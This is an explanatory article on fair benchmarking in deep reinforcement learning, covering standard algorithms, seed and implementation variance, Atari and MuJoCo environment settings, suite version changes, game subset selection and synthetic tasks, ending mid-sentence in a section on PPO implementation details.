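# Fair benchmarks for deep reinforcement learning: environments, degrees of change and evaluation protocol

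## What a comparison of two learning methods involves

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The agent acts on an environment, which in research is nearly always a simulation, such as an old video game or a jointed robot in a physics engine. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks for the parts of the agent that learn. Researchers usually argue for a new method by running it and older methods (the baselines) on a set of environments (a suite) and publishing a table in which the new method scores higher. That table is evidence for the new method only if nothing else differed between the rows, and in this field many other things can differ without anyone noticing.

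### Agents, environments and returns

At each time step the agent receives an observation and chooses an action, and the environment returns a reward (a single number) and the next observation. Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017), in *Rainbow*, formalise this loop in the usual way, as a Markov decision process. This is a tuple $\langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, T, r, \gamma \rangle$ with

$$T(s,a,s') = \Pr(s' \mid s, a), \qquad r(s,a) = \mathbb{E}(\text{next reward} \mid s, a).$$

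Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions. $T$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, $r$ gives the expected reward, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, is the discount factor. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Benchmarks often do not strictly meet this assumption. A single frame of an Atari game shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, so *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) gave its network the last four frames at once.

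A policy, written $\pi$, assigns a probability to each action in each state. An episode runs from a start state to an end state, such as one game from first move to game over. The return is the sum of the rewards, here with later rewards discounted:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}.$$

The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected return. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away is weighted at about 37%. Many deep methods discount during training even when the task has no discount. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues treat that discount as a hyperparameter of the agent, a setting chosen by the experimenter rather than learned, and they want the reported score to be undiscounted.

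### Five methods that recur

DQN, the deep Q-network of Mnih and colleagues, estimates for every available action the return that will follow from it. It then takes the action with the highest estimate, except that with a small probability it acts at random in order to explore. It stores past transitions in a replay memory and trains on random draws from that memory. In the version that Hessel and colleagues describe, training lowers the squared error

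$$\left(R_{t+1} + \gamma \max_{a'} q_{\bar\theta}(S_{t+1},a') - q_\theta(S_t,A_t)\right)^2,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's current weights and $\bar\theta$ for an older copy, the target network, which the program refreshes from time to time. The maximum over $a'$ requires a short list of possible actions. The Atari games that Mnih and colleagues used have between 4 and 18.

Rainbow is DQN with six published improvements. It corrects DQN's tendency to overestimate values, replays the more informative transitions more often, and splits the network into a part for the state and a part for the actions. It also looks several steps ahead, learns the whole distribution of returns instead of the average, and explores by adding noise to the network's layers.

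*Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (2015) introduced DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), which adapts DQN's ideas to continuous actions, such as the force on a joint. These actions can't be listed to find the one with the highest value. Instead, an actor network outputs a single action, and a critic network estimates its value. Training adjusts the actor's weights to raise the critic's estimate. DDPG is off-policy, meaning it can learn from data that earlier policies collected. Newer work, such as *Enhancing Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients on Continuous Control Tasks* (2025), still builds on it.

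SAC (soft actor-critic) is also an off-policy actor-critic method, but its actor chooses actions at random from a learned distribution. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, train it to maximise reward plus entropy, a measure of how random the policy is:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[r(s_t,a_t) + \alpha \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\right].$$

The temperature $\alpha$ sets how much weight SAC gives to entropy relative to reward. Dividing all rewards by $\alpha$ has the same effect, so the reward scale is itself a hyperparameter of SAC.

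PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is on-policy, which means that it collects fresh data with its current policy for each round of updates. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, maximise

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right],$$

where $\rho_t$ is the new policy's probability of an action divided by the old policy's, and $\hat{A}_t$ estimates how much better the action was than the policy's average. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, raising the probability of a good action beyond 1.2 times its old value brings no further gain, and this discourages large jumps. PPO's predecessor TRPO (trust region policy optimisation) limits the jumps with an explicit constraint, at the price of more complicated code.

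Researchers mostly test these methods in stationary environments, where $T$ and $r$ stay the same throughout training. In a non-stationary environment, the rewards, dynamics or observations follow rules that change over time, abruptly or gradually. For example, the floor under a walking robot might turn slippery halfway through training. A network's training data can shift even in a stationary environment. Mnih and colleagues point out that if the action that looks best switches from left to right, the training samples switch too. The targets in DQN's loss also change whenever the weights do. A network that trains for a long time on shifting data may suffer loss of plasticity, a decline in its ability to learn from new data. A method with this weakness can perform well in a short run but fail to adapt when the rules change late in training.

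### From choosing tasks to printing a table

Most of the field's evidence for new methods comes from benchmark comparisons. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, found 188 papers on reinforcement learning in the 2022 proceedings of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Excluding papers whose main contribution was theory left 144. Of these, 131 (91%) included benchmarks, which compare the performance of at least two methods on one or more environments. Only 51 (35%) included experiments designed to explain how a method works. Ablation studies, which vary components or settings to see how performance changes, appeared in 73. A paper could count in several categories.

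The comparison in the PPO paper is a good example because Schulman and colleagues state many of their choices explicitly. They began with seven simulated robotics tasks from OpenAI Gym, a public collection of environments. The tasks included HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, and Hopper, a one-legged jumper. They chose these tasks because they needed little enough computation to allow a search over hyperparameters. The choice of environments can determine how methods rank, since each environment favors particular strengths, and an environment's settings can also affect the ranking enough to decide it. Hessel and colleagues, for example, ended Atari episodes after 30 minutes of simulated play and started each with a random number of idle actions.

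The researcher then needs code for the baselines, and may write it or download an existing implementation. Two implementations of the same method can score differently.

Hyperparameters also have to be set, and the method that is tuned more gains an advantage unrelated to its central idea. Schulman and colleagues tried eleven variants and settings of their update rule on the seven tasks. Clipping with $\epsilon = 0.2$ did best, so they used it when comparing their method with others on the same kind of task. They describe the other methods as "tuned implementations". For Rainbow, Hessel and colleagues started from the values in the original papers and adjusted the most sensitive ones by hand, because there were too many combinations to search them all.

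The next choice is training length, which was one million time steps per task for PPO. Patterson and colleagues recommend fixing the number of steps rather than episodes, since episodes vary in length and some agents would otherwise get far more experience than others. The stopping point can also affect which setting looks best. When Hessel and colleagues varied how many steps Rainbow looks ahead, three and five both did well early on, and three was ahead only by the end.

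Chance also affects the results. A run is one complete training of one agent from fresh random weights, and its seed is the number that fixes the random choices. Runs of the same method differ because each agent starts with different weights and trains on a different stream of data. Schulman and colleagues used three seeds on each of seven tasks, for a total of 21 runs per setting.

Each run must also yield a score, and the choice of score can change which method wins. The PPO paper compares PPO with A2C and ACER, two other actor-critic methods, on 49 Atari games. By average reward over the whole of training, PPO won 30 games, ACER 18 and A2C one. By average reward over the last 100 episodes, ACER won 28, PPO 19 and A2C one, with one tie. Both scores are valid, but the first favours fast learning and the second favours final performance. Reporting only one of them would have made either PPO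 or ACER look like the clear winner.

Researchers must also choose which version of the agent to score. Hessel and colleagues re-evaluated the best snapshot from each agent's training, which favors methods whose performance rises and then collapses.

Finally, researchers have to combine the returns into one number. For the robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues rescaled each environment so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1, then averaged over the 21 runs. Clipping with $\epsilon = 0.2$ scored 0.82, clipping with $\epsilon = 0.1$ scored 0.76, and the update with no limit on its size scored −0.39. That last average is negative only because of HalfCheetah, one of the seven environments, where the unlimited update did far worse than random play. Hessel and colleagues preferred the median across Atari games for a similar reason. A few games, such as Atlantis, have scores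 orders of magnitude above the human level and dominate the mean. The PPO table also gives no measure of spread, so a reader cannot tell from it whether the gap between 0.82 and 0.76 is larger than chance would produce.

### The experiments of Henderson and colleagues

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, made these problems widely known by keeping the method fixed and varying the rest of the experimental setup. They tested four methods for continuous control: TRPO, DDPG, PPO and ACKTR (an actor-critic method with its own way of limiting the size of updates). They ran the experiments mostly on Hopper and HalfCheetah, with five seeds per setting.

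Network size had some of the largest effects. The table gives average returns after two million time steps, with standard errors, for three policy network sizes that were common in the literature.

| Units in each hidden layer | PPO, Hopper | DDPG, Hopper | PPO, HalfCheetah | DDPG, HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 2790 ± 62 | 1632 ± 459 | 2201 ± 323 | 4198 ± 606 |
| 100, 50, 25 | 2592 ± 196 | 2142 ± 436 | 1314 ± 340 | 5600 ± 601 |
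| 400, 300 | 61 ± 33 | 1419 ± 313 | −1180 ± 444 | 5579 ± 354 |

PPO easily beats DDPG on Hopper with the small network but barely learns with the large one, probably because each update with the large network changed the policy about 33 times as much, by the measure Henderson and colleagues used. PPO would then have needed a different learning rate or clipping range for the large network. If an experimenter had given both methods the large network to be fair, DDPG would have won.

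Reward scaling had less consistent effects. Earlier papers had often multiplied DDPG's rewards by 0.1 during training. Henderson and colleagues tried a range of factors and found large effects that differed between environments. On HalfCheetah, DDPG could fail to learn with factors below 0.01, and adding layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, changed the results again.

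A test of the effect of code compared three public programs for TRPO: the original, one from the rllab library and one from OpenAI's Baselines library. With the 64-unit policy network, their average returns were 2674, 1303 and 2828 respectively on Hopper, and 1939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah. The Baselines program did as well as any on Hopper but worst on HalfCheetah. Hidden details of the code don't explain all of these differences, because the rllab program estimated values with a linear function and the other two used a neural network. A results table would still have labelled all three only as "TRPO".

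The ranking of the methods changed with the environment. In a comparison on four tasks, DDPG had the highest average return on HalfCheetah (5037, against 3043 for PPO) and the lowest on Hopper (1632, against 2715). The 95% confidence intervals of DDPG and PPO overlap on HalfCheetah, so the Hopper result is more reliable. Henderson and colleagues attribute the Hopper result to DDPG's exploratory noise, which causes falls in a task where the agent falls easily and a fall ends the episode. On a third task, Swimmer, they found that an agent could get a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing, without swimming properly. They therefore advise researchers to show videos of the learned behaviour along with the returns.

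In their best-known experiment, they trained TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah with identical settings and different seeds, split the runs into two groups of five, and averaged each group. The two average learning curves diverged. A two-sample t-test, averaged over the course of training, gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016, which in an ordinary paper would pass as proof that one method beats another. Both groups used the same method, so the result was a false positive. A single split cannot show how often false positives occur, and successive points on a learning curve are far from independent, so the p-value deserves little weight. The experiment does show that comparing two groups of five runs can produce a convincing difference even when the method is the same. It is harder to determine how many runs would be enough.

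Five runs was normal at the time, or even generous. Among the earlier papers that Henderson and colleagues checked, several averaged five runs and one averaged three. Two reported only their best runs, in one case the top two or three, which raises the average and leaves out the failures.

A few months later, Haarnoja and colleagues cited the study on DDPG's brittleness and presented SAC's similar results across seeds as a merit. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) called the seed experiment perhaps the most shocking of the findings, and individually examined the sources of randomness that a single seed combines.

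## Standard environments and the settings that change them

DDPG and PPO swapped ranks between HalfCheetah and Hopper, so the choice of tasks can decide a comparison. Researchers usually take tasks from a suite that others have used, which makes results easier to compare. But naming the suite leaves much of the test unspecified, because most suites have options that change the task, and their maintainers sometimes change it too.

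### The main suites

| Suite | Tasks | Observations | Actions | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arcade Learning Environment | about 60 Atari games | the screen, 210 × 160 pixels | up to 18 joystick and button combinations | game points, on a different scale in each game |
| Gymnasium MuJoCo | 11 robot and balancing tasks | positions and velocities of the body parts | continuous forces and torques | a sum of terms that differs between tasks |
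| DeepMind Control Suite | robot and balancing tasks | positions and velocities, or images | continuous forces and torques | 0 to 1 per step |
| Procgen | 16 video games with generated levels | 64 × 64 pixel images | 15 discrete actions | specific to each game |

The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) connects agents to an emulator of the Atari 2600, a 1970s games console. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes the challenge as doing well in as many games as possible without game-specific information, generally from the video picture alone. The return is the undiscounted game score. Agents commonly train for 200 million frames, or about 38 days of continuous play.

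MuJoCo is a physics engine that simulates jointed bodies and their contacts. The Farama Foundation's *MuJoCo* page lists eleven tasks that run on it in Gymnasium, the successor to OpenAI Gym, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid run. In Hopper, the agent reads 11 numbers and sets three joint torques. According to the Farama Foundation's *Hopper* page, the default reward at each step is

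$$r = 1 + \frac{dx}{dt} - 0.001\,\lVert a \rVert^2.$$

At each step, the robot earns a bonus of 1 for being "healthy", which roughly means upright, plus a reward equal to its forward speed, minus a penalty for large torques. By default, the episode ends when the robot becomes unhealthy or after 1,000 steps. Standing still until the time limit therefore earns about 1,000 points, compared with a listed reward threshold of 3,800.

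The DeepMind Control Suite also runs on MuJoCo, but all its tasks share a common reward structure (Tassa et al., *DeepMind Control Suite*, 2018). Episodes last 1,000 steps and returns always fall between 0 and 1,000, so averages across tasks are easy to interpret. According to *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (2021), the suite was built partly because earlier MuJoCo tasks lacked a common scale. The tasks still differ in how informative their rewards are. For example, one task rewards the agent only when a ball lands in a cup, while pole-balancing gives a continuous signal (*Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images*, 2019).

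*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe et al., 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games that test generalisation. A program generates each level's layout, graphics and object positions. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) sets out the standard protocol. In easy mode the agent trains on 200 levels for 25 million steps, and in hard mode on 500 levels for 200 million steps. It is then tested on levels drawn from the full distribution, nearly all of them new to it. PPO scores markedly lower on the test levels than on the training levels in every game. Atari scores don't measure this kind of generalisation, because the agent trains and tests on the same game.

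### Atari is a family of tasks

Most researchers use the ALE's Atari games through a library such as Gymnasium, Dopamine, Stable-Baselines3 or CleanRL, which adds its own options to the ALE's. In *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, Castro (2025) examines how each of these options affects the underlying Markov decision process. He also trained DQN with different values for several of them, using five seeds for each value, and found that frame skip, frame stacking, the action set and the treatment of lost lives could all have a large effect on its scores.

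**Frame skip** is the number of frames for which the emulator repeats each action. The console produces 60 frames a second, so a frame skip of 4 leaves the agent 15 decisions a second. Skipping frames simplifies the learning problem and speeds up the simulation, but limits how finely the agent can time its moves. The first ALE papers used 5, and 4 became the norm after Mnih and colleagues chose it for their 2015 version of DQN. Libraries usually merge the last two frames of each repeated action, because the Atari hardware drew some objects only on alternate frames.

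**Frame stacking** gives the network several recent observations at once. With the usual stack of 4 and a frame skip of 4, the input spans about a quarter of a second. Castro interprets DQN's sensitivity to both settings as a sign that a single screen does not show the full state, and argues that researchers should describe the ALE as partially observable.

**Reduced action sets** leave out joystick positions that duplicate others. The joystick and button allow 18 combinations, but in Phoenix, for example, the ALE offers only 8 by default. Random exploration then chooses among fewer actions, which changes the difficulty of the game.

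**Random no-op starts** exist because the emulator always begins a game in the same state. In 2015, Mnih and colleagues started each episode with a random number of idle actions, up to 30, and the libraries have kept that maximum as their default.

**Reward clipping** limits every reward to the range from −1 to 1 during training. This lets the same learning rate work for games with very different scores, but the agent can no longer distinguish a reward of 1 from a reward of 1,000. It therefore earns more for hitting two targets worth 1 point each than for hitting one target worth 1,000. Papers report the unclipped score, which is not the quantity the agent is trained to maximise.

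**Ending an episode when a life is lost** can teach the agent to avoid dying, since no reward follows the loss. Mnih and colleagues did this in training in 2015 but let evaluation episodes run for the whole game. Later work found that this could hurt performance, and Machado and colleagues recommend ending episodes only when the game is over. Castro found that the option is off by default in Dopamine and Gymnasium and on by default in CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3. A baseline trained in CleanRL and a new method trained in Dopamine, both with default settings, are therefore being compared on different tasks.

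Time limits also affect scores. Most published Atari results use a limit of 108,000 frames, or 30 minutes of play, but the Go-Explore method used 400,000. Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2022) point out in *Atari-5* that in the shooting game Demon Attack, a short limit rewards taking risks to score quickly, while a long one rewards staying alive.

Even an exact environment name may not specify all the settings. The Farama Foundation's *Environments* page, the current reference for Atari, lists two main versions of each game. BreakoutNoFrameskip-v4 has no frame skip and executes every action as given. ALE/Breakout-v5 has a frame skip of 4 and randomly repeats earlier actions. Older Farama documentation gives the v5 defaults as a frame skip of 5 and all 18 actions, so the label "v5" alone does not identify the frame skip or the action set. Breakout also has 12 game modes and two difficulty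 levels, and the game stays frozen until the player presses the fire button. The wrappers in CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3 press it automatically after a reset.

The combined effect of these settings can be large. Rainbow's median score across games was 223% of the human level in one set of published results and 147% in another, a gap larger than many of the improvements that papers claim. Aitchison and colleagues, who compared the two sets, suspect that the environment settings caused the difference, though they also note that results for such methods depend heavily on code.

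### Memorised games and sticky actions

Games in the original ALE are deterministic, so the same actions from the same start always produce the same result. An agent can score well by finding one good sequence of actions and replaying it without looking at the screen, and no-op starts do little to prevent this.

Machado and colleagues tested a program called the Brute, which stores the action sequences it has tried in a tree. It follows the best sequence so far, occasionally deviating at random to look for a better one. In an earlier comparison under a different protocol, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

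Their remedy is sticky actions. At every frame the emulator ignores the agent's new action $a$ with probability $\varsigma$ and repeats the action it executed in the previous frame:

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma, \\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma. \end{cases}$$

A new action that the agent keeps choosing then takes effect exactly $k$ frames late with probability $\varsigma^k(1-\varsigma)$. At the recommended $\varsigma = 0.25$, three quarters of new actions take effect at once and the average delay is a third of a frame. With a frame skip of 4, the old action lasts for all four frames only about 0.4% of the time. An agent that watches the screen can correct for these delays, but a memorised sequence of actions soon stops matching the state of the game.

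The table gives average scores over the last 100 training episodes, after 50 million frames.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

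When the games were deterministic, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders. With sticky actions, it scored lower than DQN on all five games, while DQN's scores barely changed.

Machado and colleagues considered other sources of randomness. No-op starts and random starting positions leave the rest of the episode deterministic, so methods like the Brute still do well. Replacing some actions with random ones can be fatal in a game like Q\*bert, where one wrong move can send the player off the edge of a pyramid. A sticky action is milder because the agent can switch to doing nothing before it reaches the edge.

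Sticky actions make some games harder. In the same experiments, a linear learning method's score on Space Invaders fell from 723 to 583, and the Farama Foundation warns that the setting can lower an agent's performance. A fair table therefore cannot mix scores from games with sticky actions and scores from deterministic games. The ALE has had sticky actions on by default since version 0.5.0, according to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*. But they are off in the NoFrameskip-v4 environments, which the foundation describes as the most popular.

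### Two versions of Hopper

Robot tasks have fewer preprocessing options than Atari, but similar tasks in different suites can still lead to opposite conclusions. *Can we hop in general* (Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton, 2024) compares the Hopper tasks in OpenAI Gym and the DeepMind Control Suite. In both, the robot has to hop forward without falling over. In the Control Suite version, the robot has an extra link and joint, the reward per step stays between 0 and 1, and episodes continue after a fall, so a fallen robot can spend most of an episode on the floor with no reward.

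They ran three reward-driven methods with 30 seeds each: SAC and two model-based methods, MBPO and ALM, which also learn to predict the environment. All three were originally published with results on the Gym version. On that version, the model-based methods matched or beat SAC. On the Control Suite version, SAC learned with difficulty, and neither model-based method earned any reward. Whether a paper favoured learning a model would therefore have depended on which version of Hopper it used.

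Early termination seemed the obvious cause of the reversal, so Voelcker and colleagues also ran the Gym version without it. MBPO got worse, but SAC and ALM scored about as well as before. Early termination therefore explains only part of the reversal, and the study does not separate the effects of the extra joint and the different reward. Another model-based method, TD-MPC2, does well on the Control Suite's Hopper, so the result does not show that model-based learning in general fails there.

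A fourth method, DIAYN, learns behaviours that are easy to tell apart, without using rewards. In the original paper it learned a variety of hopping movements, but on the Control Suite version it learned distinct static poses. Falling doesn't end the episode there, so the agent can easily produce distinguishable behaviours by lying on the floor in different positions. Part of what looked like a property of the method therefore came from the environment's termination rule.

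Differences in results between the two Hoppers matter even if the tasks' different bodies and rewards explain them, because researchers use Hopper as a stand-in for legged movement in general. Voelcker and colleagues argue that if results do not carry over between the two, nobody knows what wider class of problems either one represents.

### Changes between versions

Meta-World is a suite of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer or placing an object. Researchers use it to train one agent on many tasks at once. Its original reward functions, now called V1, could give a reward of around 1,200 per step for success in the pick-and-place task. The maintainers later overwrote them with a second set, V2, whose rewards stay between 0 and 10. They did not document the change clearly, and papers kept comparing new results with numbers from the old rewards.

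*Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) reran three methods, SM, PaCo and MOORE, under both sets with ten seeds each. The methods differ in how they share parts of the network between tasks. The "published" column comes from the paper that introduced MOORE. All figures are success rates in per cent on a set of ten tasks.

| Method | Published | Rerun with V1 | Rerun with V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
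| SM | 71.8 | 71.4 | 84.9 |
| PaCo | 85.4 | 26.2 | 73.6 |
| MOORE | 88.7 | 61.4 | 83.2 |

In the published figures, MOORE leads SM by almost 17 points. When both methods use the same rewards, SM leads by about 2 points under V2 and by 10 under V1. SM's published score is very close to its V1 rerun, while MOORE's is much closer to its V2 rerun, so the original table compared the methods on different rewards. The choice of rewards doesn't explain all the differences between published and rerun scores, because PaCo and MOORE also scored below their published results under V2. On the full set of 50 tasks, MOORE's published 12-point lead over SM nearly disappeared under V2.

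McLean and colleagues kept both reward sets in their new release and let the user choose between them. They also advise researchers to run baselines themselves instead of copying numbers from earlier papers.

Gymnasium numbers the versions of its MuJoCo environments, which makes changes easier to trace, but results can still depend on the version. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* describes, among other changes, a correction to a two-legged walker whose right foot had less than half the friction of its left. Another correction fixes the bonus for being healthy, which earlier versions also gave to unhealthy robots. Under the default rules, an episode ends as soon as the robot becomes unhealthy, so this error should affect only the last step. Even so, the foundation reports that agents learn faster after the correction.

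The simulation software can also change the task. The Farama Foundation warns that in version 3 of the four-legged Ant environment, newer releases of the software that connects it to the simulator could leave all contact forces at zero. That removes a penalty from the reward, even though the environment's name stays the same.

### Which games to include

Few groups have the resources to run every Atari game, and papers have used many different selections. Castro compared DQN with Rainbow on several subsets, using five seeds per game and the same aggregate score throughout. The ranking could change dramatically with the subset. The choice of games can thus obscure even the difference between DQN and its improved successor, so it can easily determine which of two similar methods scores higher. An author who chooses the games after seeing the results has a lot of freedom to favor one method.

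Aitchison and colleagues replaced hand-picked subsets with a statistical selection. They collected published scores for 62 algorithms, each with results on at least 40 of the 57 standard games, and looked for the five games that best predict the median over all 57. They first rescaled each score so that random play is 0 and human play is 100. Because the results still spanned several orders of magnitude, they took logarithms:

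$$\phi(x) = \log_{10}(1 + \max(0, x)).$$

For every eligible set of five games, they then fitted a linear regression from the five log scores to the log of the median, and kept the set with the lowest error on algorithms left out of the fit. The selected games were Battle Zone, Double Dunk, Name This Game, Phoenix and Q\*bert, and the weighted combination of their scores is called Atari-5.

| Games used | Share of variance explained ($R^2$) | Approximate error in the median |
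|---|---|---|
| Name This Game alone | 0.864 | 27.4% |
| Atari-5 | 0.984 | 10.4% |
| Best ten-game set that includes Atari-5 | 0.992 | 7.2% |
| The seven games of the first DQN paper | 0.756 | 38.9% |

One well-chosen game predicted the median score better than the seven games Mnih and colleagues used to introduce DQN. Some games carry almost no information about the rest, such as Pong, where most algorithms reach the maximum score.

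No subset of games can preserve every ranking, because two algorithms that differ only on a game outside the subset will tie. With non-negative weights, though, an algorithm that is at least as good as another on every game never ranks below it. Aitchison and colleagues also applied Atari-5 to results from a paper outside their data. It underestimated the medians of the four algorithms by 19% on average, but the error fell to about 7% when they expressed each score relative to Rainbow's. Atari-5 also reversed the order of C51 and IQN, estimating their medians as 96 and 95 when the actual values are 109 and 129.

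Atari-5 is therefore good for ranking methods whose performance differs widely, but too coarse to detect small differences. It also predicts poorly for games that are hard to explore, where many algorithms do no better than random play, and the Atari-5 paper recommends testing on those games separately. Atari-5 scores have their own bias, so they are comparable only with other Atari-5 scores. Castro objects more generally that any single summary hides the games on which a method gains or loses, and he prefers game-by-game analysis.

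### Separate environments for tuning and testing

Hyperparameters tuned on the same games that appear in the final table may suit only those games. Supervised learning avoids a similar problem by keeping test data separate from training data. The 2013 ALE paper proposed doing the same for games by choosing hyperparameters on five training games, then freezing them and evaluating on the rest. The agent still learns each test game from scratch, so only the hyperparameters carry over. Procgen instead splits levels into training and test sets, so the trained agent itself is evaluated on new levels.

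Machado and colleagues found that later papers were inconsistent in separating tuning games from test games. Some tuned on the whole suite, and others tuned separately for each game. Castro reports that separation has since become less common, and recommends that the two sets be disjoint. Aitchison and colleagues provide a ready-made tuning set of Assault, Ms. Pacman and Yar's Revenge, none of which is in Atari-5. Competition organisers can go further by creating their own test games. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) reports that the organisers of the 2020 NeurIPS Procgen contest built four extra environments for evaluation.

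Separating tuning games from test games helps only to the extent that the two sets differ. Alien and Ms. Pacman have nearly the same rules, and Aitchison and colleagues found that scores on these two games were more strongly correlated than scores on any other pair. Tuning on one and testing on the other would be a weak test of generality. Public test games also become less useful over the years, because researchers learn which ideas work on them even if no single paper tunes on them.

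### Synthetic tasks with known optimal policies

In all four standard suites, the best possible policy is generally unknown. A researcher can compare a method's return on HalfCheetah with those of other methods, but not with the highest possible return, so it is unclear exactly how much room for improvement remains. The environments also combine several difficulties. If a method fails on a game with a large screen, rare rewards and long episodes, a researcher cannot tell from the score which of these caused the failure.

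Pleiss, Schmidt and Schiffer (2026), in *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning*, construct tasks in which the experimenter knows the answer in advance. States and actions are lists of numbers between 0 and 1. A fixed formula mixes the action into the current state to produce the next one, and folds the result back into the same range. A second network with fixed random weights defines the target action $a^*_t$ for every state. With $N_a$ action dimensions, the reward depends on how close the agent's action $a_t$ comes to the target:

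$$\hat r_t = \max\left(0,\ 4\left(1 - \frac{1}{N_a}\lVert a_t - a_t^* \rVert_1 - 0.75\right)\right).$$

A perfect match gives a reward of 1, and an error of 0.25 gives 0, which is the average error of an agent that always outputs 0.5 when targets are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The experimenter can therefore calculate exactly how much reward the agent gave up at each step, called its regret. The experimenter can also vary state size, action size, the complexity of the target policy and the frequency of rewards independently.

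Pleiss and colleagues ran PPO, SAC and TD3 (a successor to DDPG) on these tasks with ten seeds. PPO performed best when rewards came at long intervals. As the state and action spaces grew, SAC's performance declined least and TD3's declined fastest, although TD3 did very well on simple tasks. They also tested the agents on states outside the training range, where the match with the target actions fell by 1.4% on average just outside the range and by 5.1% in the farthest region. They present these results as a check that the environments behave sensibly rather than as discoveries. All three methods used the default hyperparameters of a standard library, so the differences may not hold for tuned versions.

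Atari's defenders value the games because reinforcement learning researchers had no part in designing them. Machado and colleagues call them free of experimenter's bias, and Castro warns that a new benchmark built to measure one ability can reintroduce that bias. A researcher who designs both the method and the test may design a test that suits the method's strengths. Professional designers made the Atari games varied and interesting for people, and nobody could have shaped them to favour DQN.

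The benchmark is not fully independent of researchers, because they chose the frame skip, the reward clipping and the rules for ending an episode. A game's score can also be a poor measure of skill. Machado and colleagues acknowledge that in some games an agent can collect small rewards in a loop and ignore what a human player would consider the point of the game.

The synthetic tasks have a more serious gap. Pleiss and colleagues state that their design excludes abrupt changes in dynamics and severe bottlenecks. The reward formula also gives an agent that matches the target the full reward in every state, whatever it did before, so the agent never has to give up reward now to reach a better position later. This kind of planning is much of what makes reinforcement learning hard, so success on these tasks is weak evidence that a method will do well on Atari or on a robot. The tasks are better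 for finding out why a method fails, for instance by increasing the number of action dimensions until it does. Showing that one method is better in general requires environments that its inventors did not design.

### What a paper must state about its task

Another group can rebuild the task if the paper gives the following, including values left at their defaults:

- the full environment names, and the versions of the environment library, wrapper library and simulator;
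- the game mode and difficulty, the robot model file, or the number and type of generated levels;
- the observations: screen or internal state, image size, colour or greyscale, merging of frames, and the number of stacked frames;
- the action set, the frame skip and the probability of sticky actions;
- the starting state, including the maximum number of no-ops and any automatic press of the fire button;
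- the version and weights of the reward function, and any clipping or scaling during training;
- what ends an episode, with lost lives, falls and time limits given separately for training and evaluation;
- the discount factor in training and in the reported score;
- the training length and its unit, since the "Atari 100k" benchmark means 100,000 agent decisions, or 400,000 frames, while the usual 200 million counts frames;
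- every environment used for tuning, every environment used for the final results, and the reason for choosing them.

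## The same algorithm in different code

Two groups can match every item on that list and still get different scores from "PPO", because a published algorithm leaves some decisions to the programmer. The PPO paper gives the clipped objective and a short training loop, but the programmer still has to choose how to initialise the networks, scale their inputs and schedule the learning rate. Any of these choices can change the return. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) lists the details a programmer has to copy to reproduce OpenAI's official PPO program. Thirteen apply to every task, nine to Atari, nine to robot tasks and six to special kinds of network or action.

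### What the PPO paper leaves open

PPO weights each action by its estimated advantage $\hat A_i$. The official program first standardises these estimates:

$$\hat A_i \leftarrow \frac{\hat A_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are their mean and standard deviation. It computes both separately for each minibatch, the random portion of the data used for one update, and not for the whole batch. A slightly good action can therefore count as bad if it lands in a minibatch of better ones. Later experiments found that this particular choice matters little, but a reader of the paper could not have known that.

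The official program also lowers the learning rate linearly to zero, starting from 0.00025 on Atari and 0.0003 on robot tasks. This makes the planned training length part of the method. An agent halfway through a run of two million steps has trained with a higher learning rate than one at the end of a run of one million, so their scores are not interchangeable.

Value clipping concerns PPO's second network, which predicts the return from each state. The obvious loss is the squared error between the prediction $V_\theta$ and its target $V_{\text{targ}}$. The official program uses

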